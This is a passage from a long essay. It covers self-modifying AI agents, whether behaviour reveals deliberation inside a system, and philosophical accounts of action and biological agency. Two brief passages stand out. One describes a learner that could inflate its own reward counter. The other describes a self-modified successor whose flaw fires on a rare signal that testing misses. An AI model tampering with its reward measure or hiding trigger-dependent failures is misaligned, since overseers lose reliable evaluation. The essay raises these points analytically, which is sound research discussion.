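But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some changes that would help. The time needed to find a proof is a more practical obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher runs many small proof-generating programs and gives each a share of time equal to its prior probability. In a language with ten instructions, a particular program of n instructions has a probability of 10⁻ⁿ. If that program takes 1,000 steps to produce its proof,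 the searcher needs on the order of 1,000 × 10ⁿ steps to find the proof. At a billion steps per second, that is about three hours for a program of 10 instructions and about three million years for one of 20.

Schmidhuber shows that this search has the best possible order of growth as problems become harder, but that result leaves out constant factors like these. The machine could reduce them by improving its searcher, but it has to find the first proof with its original searcher.

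He plays down the limits of provability by saying that if no proof of a change's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. This underrates people, who often adopt a change without proof because it worked when they tried it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine remained out of reach until powerful language-model agents appeared, and the best-known systems of that kind dropped the requirement for proof.

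### Undoing changes that don't pay

Schmidhuber had worked on learning by trial before he proposed the Gödel machine. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that changes its policy without justifying the change in advance. Before each change, it saves the parts it will replace on a stack, a list from which it always removes the newest item first. From time to time it checks whether reward has come in faster since the latest change than since the one before. If not, it restores the old version and checks the previous change in the same way. The learner can therefore return to an earlier policy, unlike the homeostat, which can only move on to another wiring when one fails.

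Suppose a learner makes change A at minute 100, change B at minute 200 and change C at minute 300. It has earned 10 points by the time of A, 30 by B, 60 by C and 66 by minute 400. It runs a check just before each change and another at minute 400.

| Counting from | Points per minute up to minute 300 | Points per minute up to minute 400 |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 0.200 | 0.165 |
| Change A | 0.250 | 0.187 |
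| Change B | 0.300 | 0.180 |
| Change C | – | 0.060 |

At minute 300, the reward rate rises with each change, so the learner keeps both A and B. At minute 400, the rate since C is lower than the rate since B, so the learner undoes C. The rate since B is now slightly lower than the rate since A, so it undoes B as well. It keeps A because the rate since A is higher than the rate over its whole life.

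B may have been a good change, since the learner earned more after B than before it, until C reduced its earnings. Because the algorithm measures everything up to the present, its assessment of a change includes gains from later changes that the first one made possible, but also losses from later changes that went wrong. If the learner had had 74 points at minute 400 instead of 66, the algorithm would have kept B.

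Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that each change gets only one trial, since the learner lives only once. The algorithm assumes that whatever has survived every check so far will remain useful. It does not guarantee that reward will keep rising or that the learner will find the best policy. If rewards arrive at random, no permanent change can be justified.

The algorithm still helped in a maze with up to seven goals, where the learner searched for short programs that led to each goal. When a program reached its goal, its instructions became more likely in future searches. With the undo rule, the learner needed about 870,000 steps for the series of tasks, compared with 1.82 million without it. At the end, 63 changes remained with the rule and 996 without it.

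One of the changes that the learner undid had made it too specialised. After it found the shortest program for the fifth goal, its probabilities favoured that program so strongly that it had trouble finding the sixth goal. As time passed without reward, its rate of reward fell. The algorithm did not diagnose the specialisation, but the fall was enough to make the learner undo some of the changes, and it then found the sixth goal sooner.

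*Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* describes policies that can modify the way they modify themselves. The success-story algorithm tests these changes the same way it tests any other, without a separate theory of what makes a learning method good.

### Testing in place of proof

The same approach reappeared with language models. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that proofs are unrealistic for such systems because even a sensible-looking change may not help. For example, an extra testing tool could confuse a coding agent if the tool suits a different set-up. Their system therefore tests each change on programming problems.

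Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which includes its tools and its procedure for tackling a problem. The system starts with one agent and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
2. The parent's language model reads the records of its attempts at the benchmark and proposes a feature to add.
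3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Unlike random mutations, the language model's proposals draw on records of what went wrong and on what the model learned in training. In the runs, agents gained the ability to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The model may weigh several possible features before it proposes one, or it may propose one without comparing it with others. So the system as a whole isn't a clear example of self-modification without deliberation.

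Only the rule for keeping agents clearly involves no deliberation, since each new agent passes or fails without being compared with others. Parents are chosen by comparing agents' scores, so that step counts as deliberation in the same limited sense as natural selection.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Two restricted versions did worse. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent, so a bad change held back everything after it.

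These results are from 2025, and SWE-bench Verified has since lost credibility. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and that many of the problems OpenAI audited had tests that rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure can't easily explain the whole gain, because the first and last agents used the same language model. Choosing the best of many agents also inflates the measured result. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 problems used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark.

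The improved code also helped other models, though by different amounts. On SWE-bench, it raised one newer model's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and another model's from 23.0% to 33.0%. An agent developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent, so some of the improvements were specific to the test used to develop them.

Much of the system stays fixed, including the language model's weights and the rules Zhang and colleagues wrote for choosing parents and keeping agents. *Hyperagents* (2026) removes some of these limits by making the modification procedure editable and extending the method beyond coding. The extension matters because an agent that is good at a task other than programming isn't necessarily good at modifying itself.

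Other successors change how the system judges a modification. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a Huxley–Gödel Machine that guides its search by the performance of an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants). This resembles the success-story algorithm, which also credits a change with what it later makes possible. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which uses simulations built from records of past discoveries to improve its exploration method before applying it to new problems. This partly returns to prediction, because the system first tries a change on a model of its task.

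### When the chooser is slightly imperfect

A rational agent needs no such tests if it predicts and chooses perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examine what happens to Everitt and colleagues' agent if it is slightly imperfect. They define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best available, measured in total discounted future utility.

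If the agent can't modify itself, its losses from any step on stay within ε. If it can, it may choose a successor that behaves worse later. A loss of δ beginning at step t counts today as only γᵗ⁻¹δ, so a choice within ε of the best today can still lead to a loss at step t of up to

ε/γᵗ⁻¹,

or up to 1/(1 − γ), the most there is to lose, if that is smaller. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit grows as follows.

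| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.08 |
| 41 | 0.68 |
| 61 | 5.6 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

If an agent always makes the choice it considers best, mistaken knowledge causes losses that don't grow over time, because the agent never adopts a successor that it considers worse. If its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 0.2 from any step on, however long it runs. If its probabilities are off by up to 0.01 instead, the limit is about 1.65. These losses can be larger than the ε-optimiser's at first. An excessive discount also causes a loss that doesn't grow.

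The exponential growth depends on the agent being able to make any change to itself at any time, never being corrected, and running indefinitely with a constant discount factor. The bound also describes the worst case. Tětek and colleagues show that some agent comes close to it, not that a typical agent would. Random errors might partly cancel out, which the researchers leave to future work to analyze.

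How serious the loss is also depends on whose standard is used. By the agent's own discounted standard, the total loss never exceeds 0.01, so nothing has gone wrong. The result is alarming only for a designer who cares about step 67 as much as step 1 and gave the agent a discount factor because planning further ahead was too hard, which is a plausible reason to use one.

### Trying a change before understanding it

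A system that tests its changes can use improvements that nobody could have proved or predicted. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, two changes in the best agent's lineage, at rounds 4 and 56, produced agents that scored lower than their parents. A rational agent could accept a temporary loss only if it foresaw the later gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the weaker agents available in its archive, so nobody had to predict that gain.

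The drawback of self-modification by trial is that the system has to run bad changes before it can reject them. The success-story algorithm's stack restores the old policy, but it can't recover the lost time or repair anything the learner broke in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues reduced these losses by running every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit, where a bad change wastes little more than computation. Even so, one run took about two weeks. Isolated testing also works only to the extent that the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the agent.

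Testing a change doesn't protect the goal behind the test. If the success-story learner could write to its own reward counter, a change that inflated the count would pass every check, and the learner would keep it for the same reason the hedonistic chess player switches. A realistic agent would reject the change because its present utility function depends on games won, not on the number on the counter. Systems that learn by trial therefore need someone to put the measure where they can't alter it.

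Repeated tests can catch the gradual decline that Tětek and colleagues describe if it lowers the score, but they are much worse at catching rare failures. With the numbers above, an ε-optimiser could adopt a successor that loses everything after one particular signal, which appears with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is only 0.009, within the permitted 0.01. (The printed version of this example appears to swap the rare signal with the common one.) A test of 200 problems, each with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the signal, would miss the flaw about 82% of the time.

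## Whether behaviour reveals deliberation inside a system

One program can pass a test by comparing possible answers and another can pass it by retrieving stored ones, and their scores don't show which program used which method. Scott Garrabrant raised the general question of whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture in a short post, which *Agent structure problem* dates to 2019.

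Roughly, a system's behaviour is agent-like if the system steers its surroundings towards a particular result in a wide range of circumstances. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) suggests that an agent-like architecture has three parts: a world model, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of candidate actions, and a representation of values for choosing between those outcomes. If agent-like behaviour were impossible without this architecture, one could establish that a system deliberates just by watching it.

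### A table that holds a conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) described a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Before the test, programmers list every message the judge could type first and write a sensible reply to each. They do the same for every message that could come next, and so on for an hour of conversation. During the test, the machine looks up the conversation so far in the resulting table and types the stored reply.

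Block imagines a machine that would respond sensibly to anything a judge typed. He thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but we can't judge the man's own ability from them. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

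The machine doesn't deliberate either, since it only retrieves one reply. The programmers did deliberate, though, and a wider version of the conjecture would accept agent-like architecture anywhere in a system's history. This version is harder to refute but less informative. A thermostat would satisfy it because an engineer designed the thermostat, but we would learn nothing about what the thermostat does when the room gets cold.

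McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, denies that a lookup table able to pass the test must be trivial. In principle, one could produce it by automatically transforming a program that models a human mind. He argues that if the original program has mental states, we should grant them to the transformed one too. But even if he is right about mental states, the argument doesn't extend to deliberation. Suppose the original program compares two replies and picks the better one. The table needs to store only that reply, so the comparison happens when the table is built, not when the judge types a message.

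### Why the size of the table matters

Block estimated that a list of hour-long conversations would have about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott assumed about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages from the judge at each of 50 turns, which gives over 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ conversations, although he gave the figure as 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰.

Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a good reply when the question is what "intelligence" means. But someone observing a real system wants to know what is likely to be inside it, and they can rule out a table too large to fit in the universe.

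A table needs an entry for every input it can handle, while a program that works out its answers can stay the same length. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns this difference into a test. If a table contains N entries, all different, even the most efficient code needs at least

N log₂ N bits

to store them. For example, 512 inputs with 512 different outputs make 1,024 entries, which take up 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 bits. A program of 10,000 bits that gets all 512 right can't be a lookup table. The behaviour alone wouldn't establish this, because a longer program could have stored every answer.

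Excluding lookup tables still leaves many mechanisms that don't deliberate. In a maze without loops, anyone who keeps to the left-hand wall will reach the exit, and this rule is short enough to satisfy a limit on program length. *Towards a formalization* therefore considers how well a system performs across a varied class of environments. It aims for a theorem that would give a formula for the least agent-like structure a program could have, based on its length, running time and performance. No such theorem exists yet, and the post treats a disproof as equally interesting.

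In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth discusses a similar conjecture, that a system which robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. An unchanging virus can make people cough all over the world, but it doesn't do so robustly, because it can't respond when they develop a vaccine.

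One reader objected that the world model and the search may be impossible to separate. He described a program that improves its plan in small steps, using temporary world models at each step and never storing an overall one. Given enough time, it would reach the same plan as a program with separate parts, though it would generally need more computation. Someone with the program's complete machine code might therefore find no world model in it.

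### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask whether a system's behaviour supports describing it as an agent or as a device. They describe a device by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. This distinction is a formal counterpart to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's contrast between mechanical and intentional explanation. They use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from how well it predicts what the system does. They tried the method on objects moving around a small grid.

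A simpler, invented case is a robot in a corridor of ten squares, numbered from left to right. It takes one step at a time, left or right. When an observer puts it on square 1, it walks right until it reaches square 7, and when she puts it on square 10, it walks left to the same square. She has seen nine steps, each from a different square.

- If the robot is a device with an arbitrary instruction for each square, each step had a probability of one half. The probability of all nine is (1/2)⁹, or 1/512.
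- If the robot is an agent that heads for one of the ten squares, the probability that its goal is square 7 is 1/10, and that goal predicts every step.

If the observer considered the two descriptions equally likely at first, the odds are now about 51 to 1 that the robot is an agent. If a robot instead stepped right from odd squares and left from even ones, its movements would fit no goal, so she would conclude that it was a device.

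But the result depends on which devices she considers. Suppose she considers only devices with a threshold, which step to the right when they are below a certain square and to the left when they are above it. If the threshold is equally likely to be any of the ten squares, the probability of the nine steps is 1/10, the same as for the agent, so the odds are even. A threshold device works like a thermostat for position, and she could not distinguish it from an agent that wants to be on square 7, however long she watched it in this corridor.

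Changing the corridor might reveal whether the robot deliberates. Suppose someone joins the two ends into a ring, so that the robot can get from square 1 to square 7 in four steps left instead of six steps right. A threshold device will still go right, but an agent that knows about the change and prefers the shorter route will go left.

### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. One of their examples is a mouse looking for cheese on slippery ice. If the ice usually carried the mouse in the opposite direction from its step, a mouse that had a chance to learn this would step away from the cheese.

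One test for agency uses causal diagrams with two layers. One layer contains ordinary variables, such as a mouse's step on ice and its final position. The other contains the mechanisms that determine those variables, including how the ice turns a step into a position and how the mouse chooses a step. Changing the ice changes how the mouse chooses, and this dependence of one mechanism on another is the sign of an agent. Psychologists run a related test when they spoil a rat's food, but they change the value of the outcome rather than the effect of the action.

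Whether a system meets the definition depends on how much opportunity it has to adapt. A heating thermostat wired to a cooler keeps the cooler running, so it doesn't meet the definition by itself. The thermostat and its manufacturer together do, because a manufacturer who knew that the device would control coolers would have reversed the contacts. Similarly, an animal's reflexes may meet the definition over thousands of generations, even though they don't over an afternoon.

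A system can also adapt without deliberating. Ashby's homeostat adapted to a reversed connection just by trying settings at random.

A system that deliberates can still fail when conditions change. *Reducing Agents* describes a robot that plays Connect 4 by searching through possible moves and replies. If someone briefly covers the top of the board as the robot is about to move, it drops its piece anyway and doesn't detect that it has made no move. The robot compares moves within the game, but its model contains nothing that could block a piece. The post also describes a simpler robot that does no search and fires a laser at anything blue. It appears to want less blue in the world until someone puts a colour-inverting lens over its camera and it starts shooting at yellow things. Failure under changed conditions therefore doesn't show whether a system deliberates.

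In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue that behaviour is too unreliable for detecting agency and that researchers should measure how a system processes information. They distinguish three classes of system. Class I systems respond to inputs without memory, Class II systems have memory but fixed rules, and Class III systems change their rules through their own activity. They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

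The classes can be hard to apply. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. More importantly, a system's class doesn't indicate whether it deliberates. The homeostat changes its own rules without comparing anything, while the Connect 4 robot compares thousands of positions under a rule that never changes.

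### A world model that one can extract from choices

Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a certain kind of behaviour does require something specific inside the system. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The present state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next state, and these probabilities don't change over time.
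- The agent accepts goals as instructions. A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of stages the agent must complete in order.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Someone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate the probability P of any transition between states. The estimate P̂ satisfies

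|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 0.7 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.02 for goals of depth 1,001. An agent that can handle deeper goals must therefore contain a more accurate model.

In the proof, an experimenter makes the agent bet. Suppose a lever drops a pellet 70% of the time, but she doesn't know this figure. She gives the agent a goal that it can achieve either by turning on a red light, pressing the lever ten times and getting more than k pellets, or by turning on a green light, pressing ten times and getting at most k. The agent can't influence how many pellets fall, so it does best by choosing the more likely result. The chance of more than six pellets is 65%, and the chance of more than seven is 38%. As the experimenter raises k, a perfect agent switches from red to green at seven,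 so she can infer that the probability is close to 0.7. She can narrow the range by using more presses.

| Presses | Value of k at which the agent switches | Probabilities that fit the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.694 to 0.704 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.6994 to 0.7004 |

An imperfect agent may choose the wrong light when the two results are almost equally likely, which makes the switching point less precise. The theorem's general limit allows for such mistakes, so it is looser than the ranges in the table.

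Richens and colleagues also proved that their result does not extend to short-sighted agents. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs to know which action is most likely to produce each result, but not how likely. If pressing a lever works 70% of the time and pulling it works 40%, the agent presses. It would make the same choice if the figures were 99% and 1%, so its choices reveal very little about the probabilities.

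The theorem doesn't apply to *E. coli* or to a thermostat either, because neither can take on new goals. A system that pursues one goal in one kind of environment may do well with a rule that suits only that goal.

Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't establish that the agent deliberates, because it concerns only the agent's policy, which here depends on the goal as well as the history. A vast table listing a good action for every combination of goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions, and the experimenter could extract the lever's probability from it with the same bets. The table would contain a world model in this sense, but it would never use the model to predict anything.

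This distinction causes a problem for Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. They hold that an agent must build a world model, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably take the best one. In their account, deliberation involves copying the model and trying out a different action in each copy. They cite the theorem to support this conception of agency, but it supports only the requirement for a world model.

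Adlam and colleagues also argue that a table is infeasible in any complex setting, so a successful agent must encode how its circumstances change the value of each action. For example, it must represent that rain makes walking less attractive. This is plausible, but a system could learn that relation and apply it directly, giving walking a lower value when it detects rain, without making a copy of its model in which it gets wet.

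### Looking inside networks that play games

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a network of 270 million parameters to play chess without searching through future moves. They used positions from 10 million games, for which Stockfish, a chess program that does search, had estimated the chance of winning after each legal move. The network learned to predict these estimates from the current position alone, and it played the move with the highest predicted value. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, but its rating against other programs was only about 2300.

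The system compares moves, so by Sourbut's definition it deliberates. But like a rat that relies on stored values, it can rank its options without working out what will follow from them. Stockfish calculated those consequences during training, and the system learned to approximate the results.

"Without search" describes the program that Ruoss and colleagues wrote around the network. The network's own layers might still perform something like a search. Jenner and colleagues (2024) investigated this possibility in the network of another chess program, Leela, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines its network with a search, but they tested the network alone, on puzzles that a weaker network had failed to solve.

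Researchers replaced a chess-playing neural network's internal activity at one square of the board with activity from a slightly different position. This disrupted the network's choice of move unusually strongly when the square was the destination of a good move later in the sequence. They also trained a simple classifier on the network's activity, and in suitable positions it identified the best move two turns ahead, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy.

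The network could represent a future move without comparing different futures. It might recognise a familiar combination and recall it as a single sequence. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs that the same network used information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play. Both effects varied greatly between positions, so the network may look ahead in some and rely on recognition in others.

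The evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure.

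Bush and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to read from the network's activity the direction from which the player would later step onto each square and the direction in which it would later push a box off each square. Together these formed a map of the network's plan. As the network computed, the planned routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers altered the activity to encode a different plan, the network's moves often changed to match. This is evidence that the network used the plan, which the classifiers alone couldn't show because a classifier can sometimes read information that a network doesn't use.

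Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly worked out how a network of this type builds its plans. Some parts of its memory store the direction in which the network will push a box from each square. The connections between these parts extend a route by one square in the corresponding direction, so they encode what a push does. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. The network therefore has part of a world model and uses it to reject one course of action in favour of another before moving a box.

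The Sokoban network makes predictions, although its training adjusted its connections according to reward, without predicting what kind of mechanism would result. Someone who knew only how the network learned could easily have called it non-deliberative. Whether a system deliberates depends on its mechanism, and neither its training nor its success is enough to show what that mechanism is.

Behaviour can still rule out some mechanisms. A rat that stops pressing a lever as soon as its food is spoiled can't be relying only on a value it stored earlier. Ruling out the others requires tracing the mechanism itself, which biologists have done for *E. coli* but not for *Stentor*. *Stentor*'s responses don't require a comparison, but they could still involve one. The Leela chess network's moves didn't obviously require look-ahead, yet researchers found evidence of it when they examined the network's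 activity.

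## Whether these processes count as decisions and actions

Biologists have traced nearly every step by which *E. coli* stops swimming straight and starts to tumble. Philosophers who argue about the cell's agency mostly accept this account, but disagree about whether the tumble is something the bacterium does or something that just happens to it. The same question arises for a frog's severed spinal cord, an ant colony and a computer program. Some of the disagreement is about what "action" and "decision" mean, and some is about facts that experiments could reveal.

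### Movements with an intention behind them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard conception of action to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On one common version, an event is a person's action if it is intentional under at least one description. For example, someone comes home and turns on the light, which alerts a burglar. "Turning on the light" and "alerting the burglar" describe the same event, but she only meant to turn on the light. Alerting the burglar is therefore something she did, though not intentionally. If she had stumbled against the switch, neither turning on the light nor alerting the burglar would have been her action.

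According to the standard theory, a movement is an intentional action if desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way and make sense of it from the person's point of view. For example, a walker picks up her umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will help. The theory explains why raising an arm differs from having the wind lift it, even if the arm follows the same path.

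Outcome devaluation comes close to testing whether a desire and a belief cause a behavior. A rat that presses a lever less once its food is spoiled was apparently pressing because it wanted the food and expected the lever to produce it. An overtrained rat keeps pressing, and a present desire for the food doesn't explain why. Defenders of the standard theory can account for most human habits, because a driver who changes gear without thinking is still carrying out her intention to get to work. But the overtrained rat's routine no longer serves the goal it was learned for.

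The theory fits arbitrary choices better. In the charity experiment, a person who pressed the left key when both charities would receive $500 had no reason to prefer left, but she intended to press one of the keys, so the press was intentional under that description. The philosopher Alfred Mele treats decisions similarly. The walker can intend to settle whether to take the umbrella, and settling it is then an intentional act whichever way she decides. It would be odd if she needed an intention to decide to take it before she could decide to take it.

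A climber's accident creates more difficulty for the theory. The climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and he intends to loosen his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His intention has caused the movement he intended, yet he hasn't dropped the man on purpose. The theory therefore has to specify the right way for an intention to cause a movement. According to the encyclopedia, this is the theory's most serious and persistent problem.

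The theory may also exclude too much. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have the necessary mental states, which would mean that a hunting dog never acts. The theory avoids this result if it covers only one important kind of action. It is then compatible with the "minimal agency" that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde attribute to bacteria, which regulate their exchanges with their surroundings in ways that keep them alive. But it then implies only that *E. coli* doesn't act intentionally, and leaves open whether it acts at all. Pacherie (2026) similarly complains in *Agency* that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

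### Frankfurt's spider

In 1978, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that even human action doesn't depend on intention. A spider that walks across its web is doing something, whereas if someone picks it up and moves it across the web, the movement merely happens to it. *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* sets out his reasoning in steps:

1. In the lives of spiders, there is a contrast between acting and merely being moved.
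2. The contrast in the lives of people is the same.
3. Spiders have no intentions and don't deliberate.
4. So intention can't explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So intention can't explain it in people either.

Frankfurt proposed that an action is a movement under the agent's guidance. In one of his examples, a driver coasting downhill may do nothing for some time because she is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, but the car is still under her guidance if she is ready to brake or steer.

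This describes many habits well. In the Amsterdam snack experiment, people who had pressed a key thousands of times still pressed it less after eating their fill. Even if a stored link between signal and response had been producing the presses, they were ready to intervene. The overtrained rat seems to lack this readiness, at least during the test.

What counts as guidance is less clear in simpler creatures. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* points out that a web's threads also guide the spider's steps, so Frankfurt has to say when guidance belongs to the agent. He recognised that some guidance inside a body doesn't belong to the agent. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, which serves a purpose, but a mechanism widens them, not the person. In *E. coli*, the receptors and CheA guide the swimming. Frankfurt's account doesn't explain what would make this the cell's own guidance rather than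 something more like the widening of a pupil.

Evidence could also undermine the claim that spiders have no intentions. The lecturer told students that no amount of research would show that spiders have intentions, but later marked this as a mistake. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* raises the case of *Portia labiata*, a jumping spider that stalks other spiders. Experiments in the 1990s found that *Portia* spiders could look at two routes before setting off and then take the one that led to prey, which suggests at least some planning.

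Frankfurt could choose a simpler animal, but then the contrast is less obviously the same as in people. A paramecium can swim or drift with the current. A toy boat can also move under its own motor or drift, and few people would conclude that the boat acts.

### Bergstra's distinction between choosing and deciding

Some accounts define decisions so narrowly that they exclude some everyday choices. Bergstra (2012), in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, reserves the word "decision" for an act that produces a tangible piece of information, which may then lead others to put the decision into effect. The decider must also occupy a role, have explicit intentions, and expect the decision to further them. Signing a contract to buy a car qualifies. A driver who brakes when a traffic light turns red has only determined an action, because nothing like a contract comes between her choice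 and the braking.

By this standard, decisions are rare. Bergstra thinks animals don't make them, because he finds it implausible that an animal produces a piece of information encoding its intentions and expectations. He also doubts that large groups of people have intentions at all. In his view, software agents choose without deciding, because they can select actions from menus without storing decisions as separate pieces of information. He also finds it hard to imagine an artificial agent with the authority to give its decisions weight, unless it is impersonating a person.

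Bergstra concedes that his claims depend on a "sufficiently exotic" definition, but the definition usefully distinguishes processes that leave a record, such as signing a contract, from those that don't, such as the tumbling of *E. coli*. A contract can still have effects after the signer has forgotten it, and other people can inspect, dispute or cancel it.

Bergstra's definition of a decision has little to do with deliberation. A chess program can compare a million positions and move a piece without deciding anything in this sense. An official who picks a contractor by tossing a coin has decided once he signs the order, provided he expects the contract to serve his purposes. So the claim that software agents choose without deciding doesn't show that they fail to compare options.

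Bergstra called decision taking an advanced but possible feature for artificial agents, and some programs now have part of it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model writes a proposal for a new feature, which is a tangible intermediate step, like the contract. It is much harder to establish whether the program also has a role, intentions and expectations.

### Whether agency explains anything

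DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue in *Biological agency* that describing a healing wound as an organism pursuing the goal of self-repair adds nothing to the science. The description doesn't predict when healing will go wrong, as when a tumour forms. An experimenter also can't remove an organism's agency, leave everything else in place and see whether the wound still heals. Biologists can instead study the signals that pass between cells and explain how natural selection tuned them.

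DiFrisco and Gawne dispute the claim that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that behaviour alone can't reveal a goal. For example, animals reliably tend towards death from many different starting points and resume that course after an interruption, but death isn't their goal.

They also deny that having a range of possible responses amounts to choice. *E. coli* switches to digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. Some chemical mixtures and heated fluids also switch between distinct patterns as conditions change, and it is hard to see why the bacterium's switch would be a choice if these are not. Some biologists reply that agency comes in degrees and that bacteria have a little. DiFrisco and Gawne compare this to saying that the wingless ancestors of birds could fly, only less well.

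In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that critics of the concept make a category error by treating agency as a rival to mechanisms or natural selection rather than as a phenomenon to explain. Photosynthesis consists of light absorption, electron transfers and other chemical steps, but the concept is still useful. Ball also argues that natural selection leaves much unexplained. A hare flees from a fox because fleeing is adaptive, but that doesn't explain when a particular hare will turn, or how its tiredness and the terrain affect the turn. He wants a general theory of how organisms combine such information and settle conflicts between goals.

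Ball is right that something can be real even though mechanisms explain it, and this answers anyone who rejects agency for that reason alone. But his comparison with photosynthesis also exposes a weakness, because a botanist can measure how much carbon dioxide a leaf takes up in the light, whereas nobody has an agreed way to measure agency. Ball also overstates his opponents' position when he says they confine cognition to humans. They accept that other animals with complex nervous systems, such as primates, may have it.

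*E. coli* supports DiFrisco and Gawne's view better than Ball's. The cell combines some conflicting signals through a single enzyme, which both aspartate and certain metal ions act on, and researchers discovered this without needing a theory of agency. A hare combines far more information, and nobody fully understands how, so a general theory could be more useful for explaining hares.

The dispute was still open in 2026. Ball returned to it that July in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, acknowledging that no theory of agency could yet support a research programme. Henry Potter, who has worked on such a theory with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, told him that the best way forward would be to develop measures for different dimensions of agency. Mitchell distrusts strict definitions because he doesn't think agency is all or nothing. DiFrisco continued to object that "agency" suggests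 higher mental processes than simple organisms have.

In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) defend applying the concept of goals much more widely, to engineered systems as well as living ones. But they emphasise empirical tests and the discovery of new capabilities over after-the-fact explanations, a standard that DiFrisco and Gawne should welcome. If viewing a tissue as goal-directed led researchers to a successful treatment they would otherwise have missed, it would be hard to argue that the idea has no scientific use.

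### Whether parts can decide

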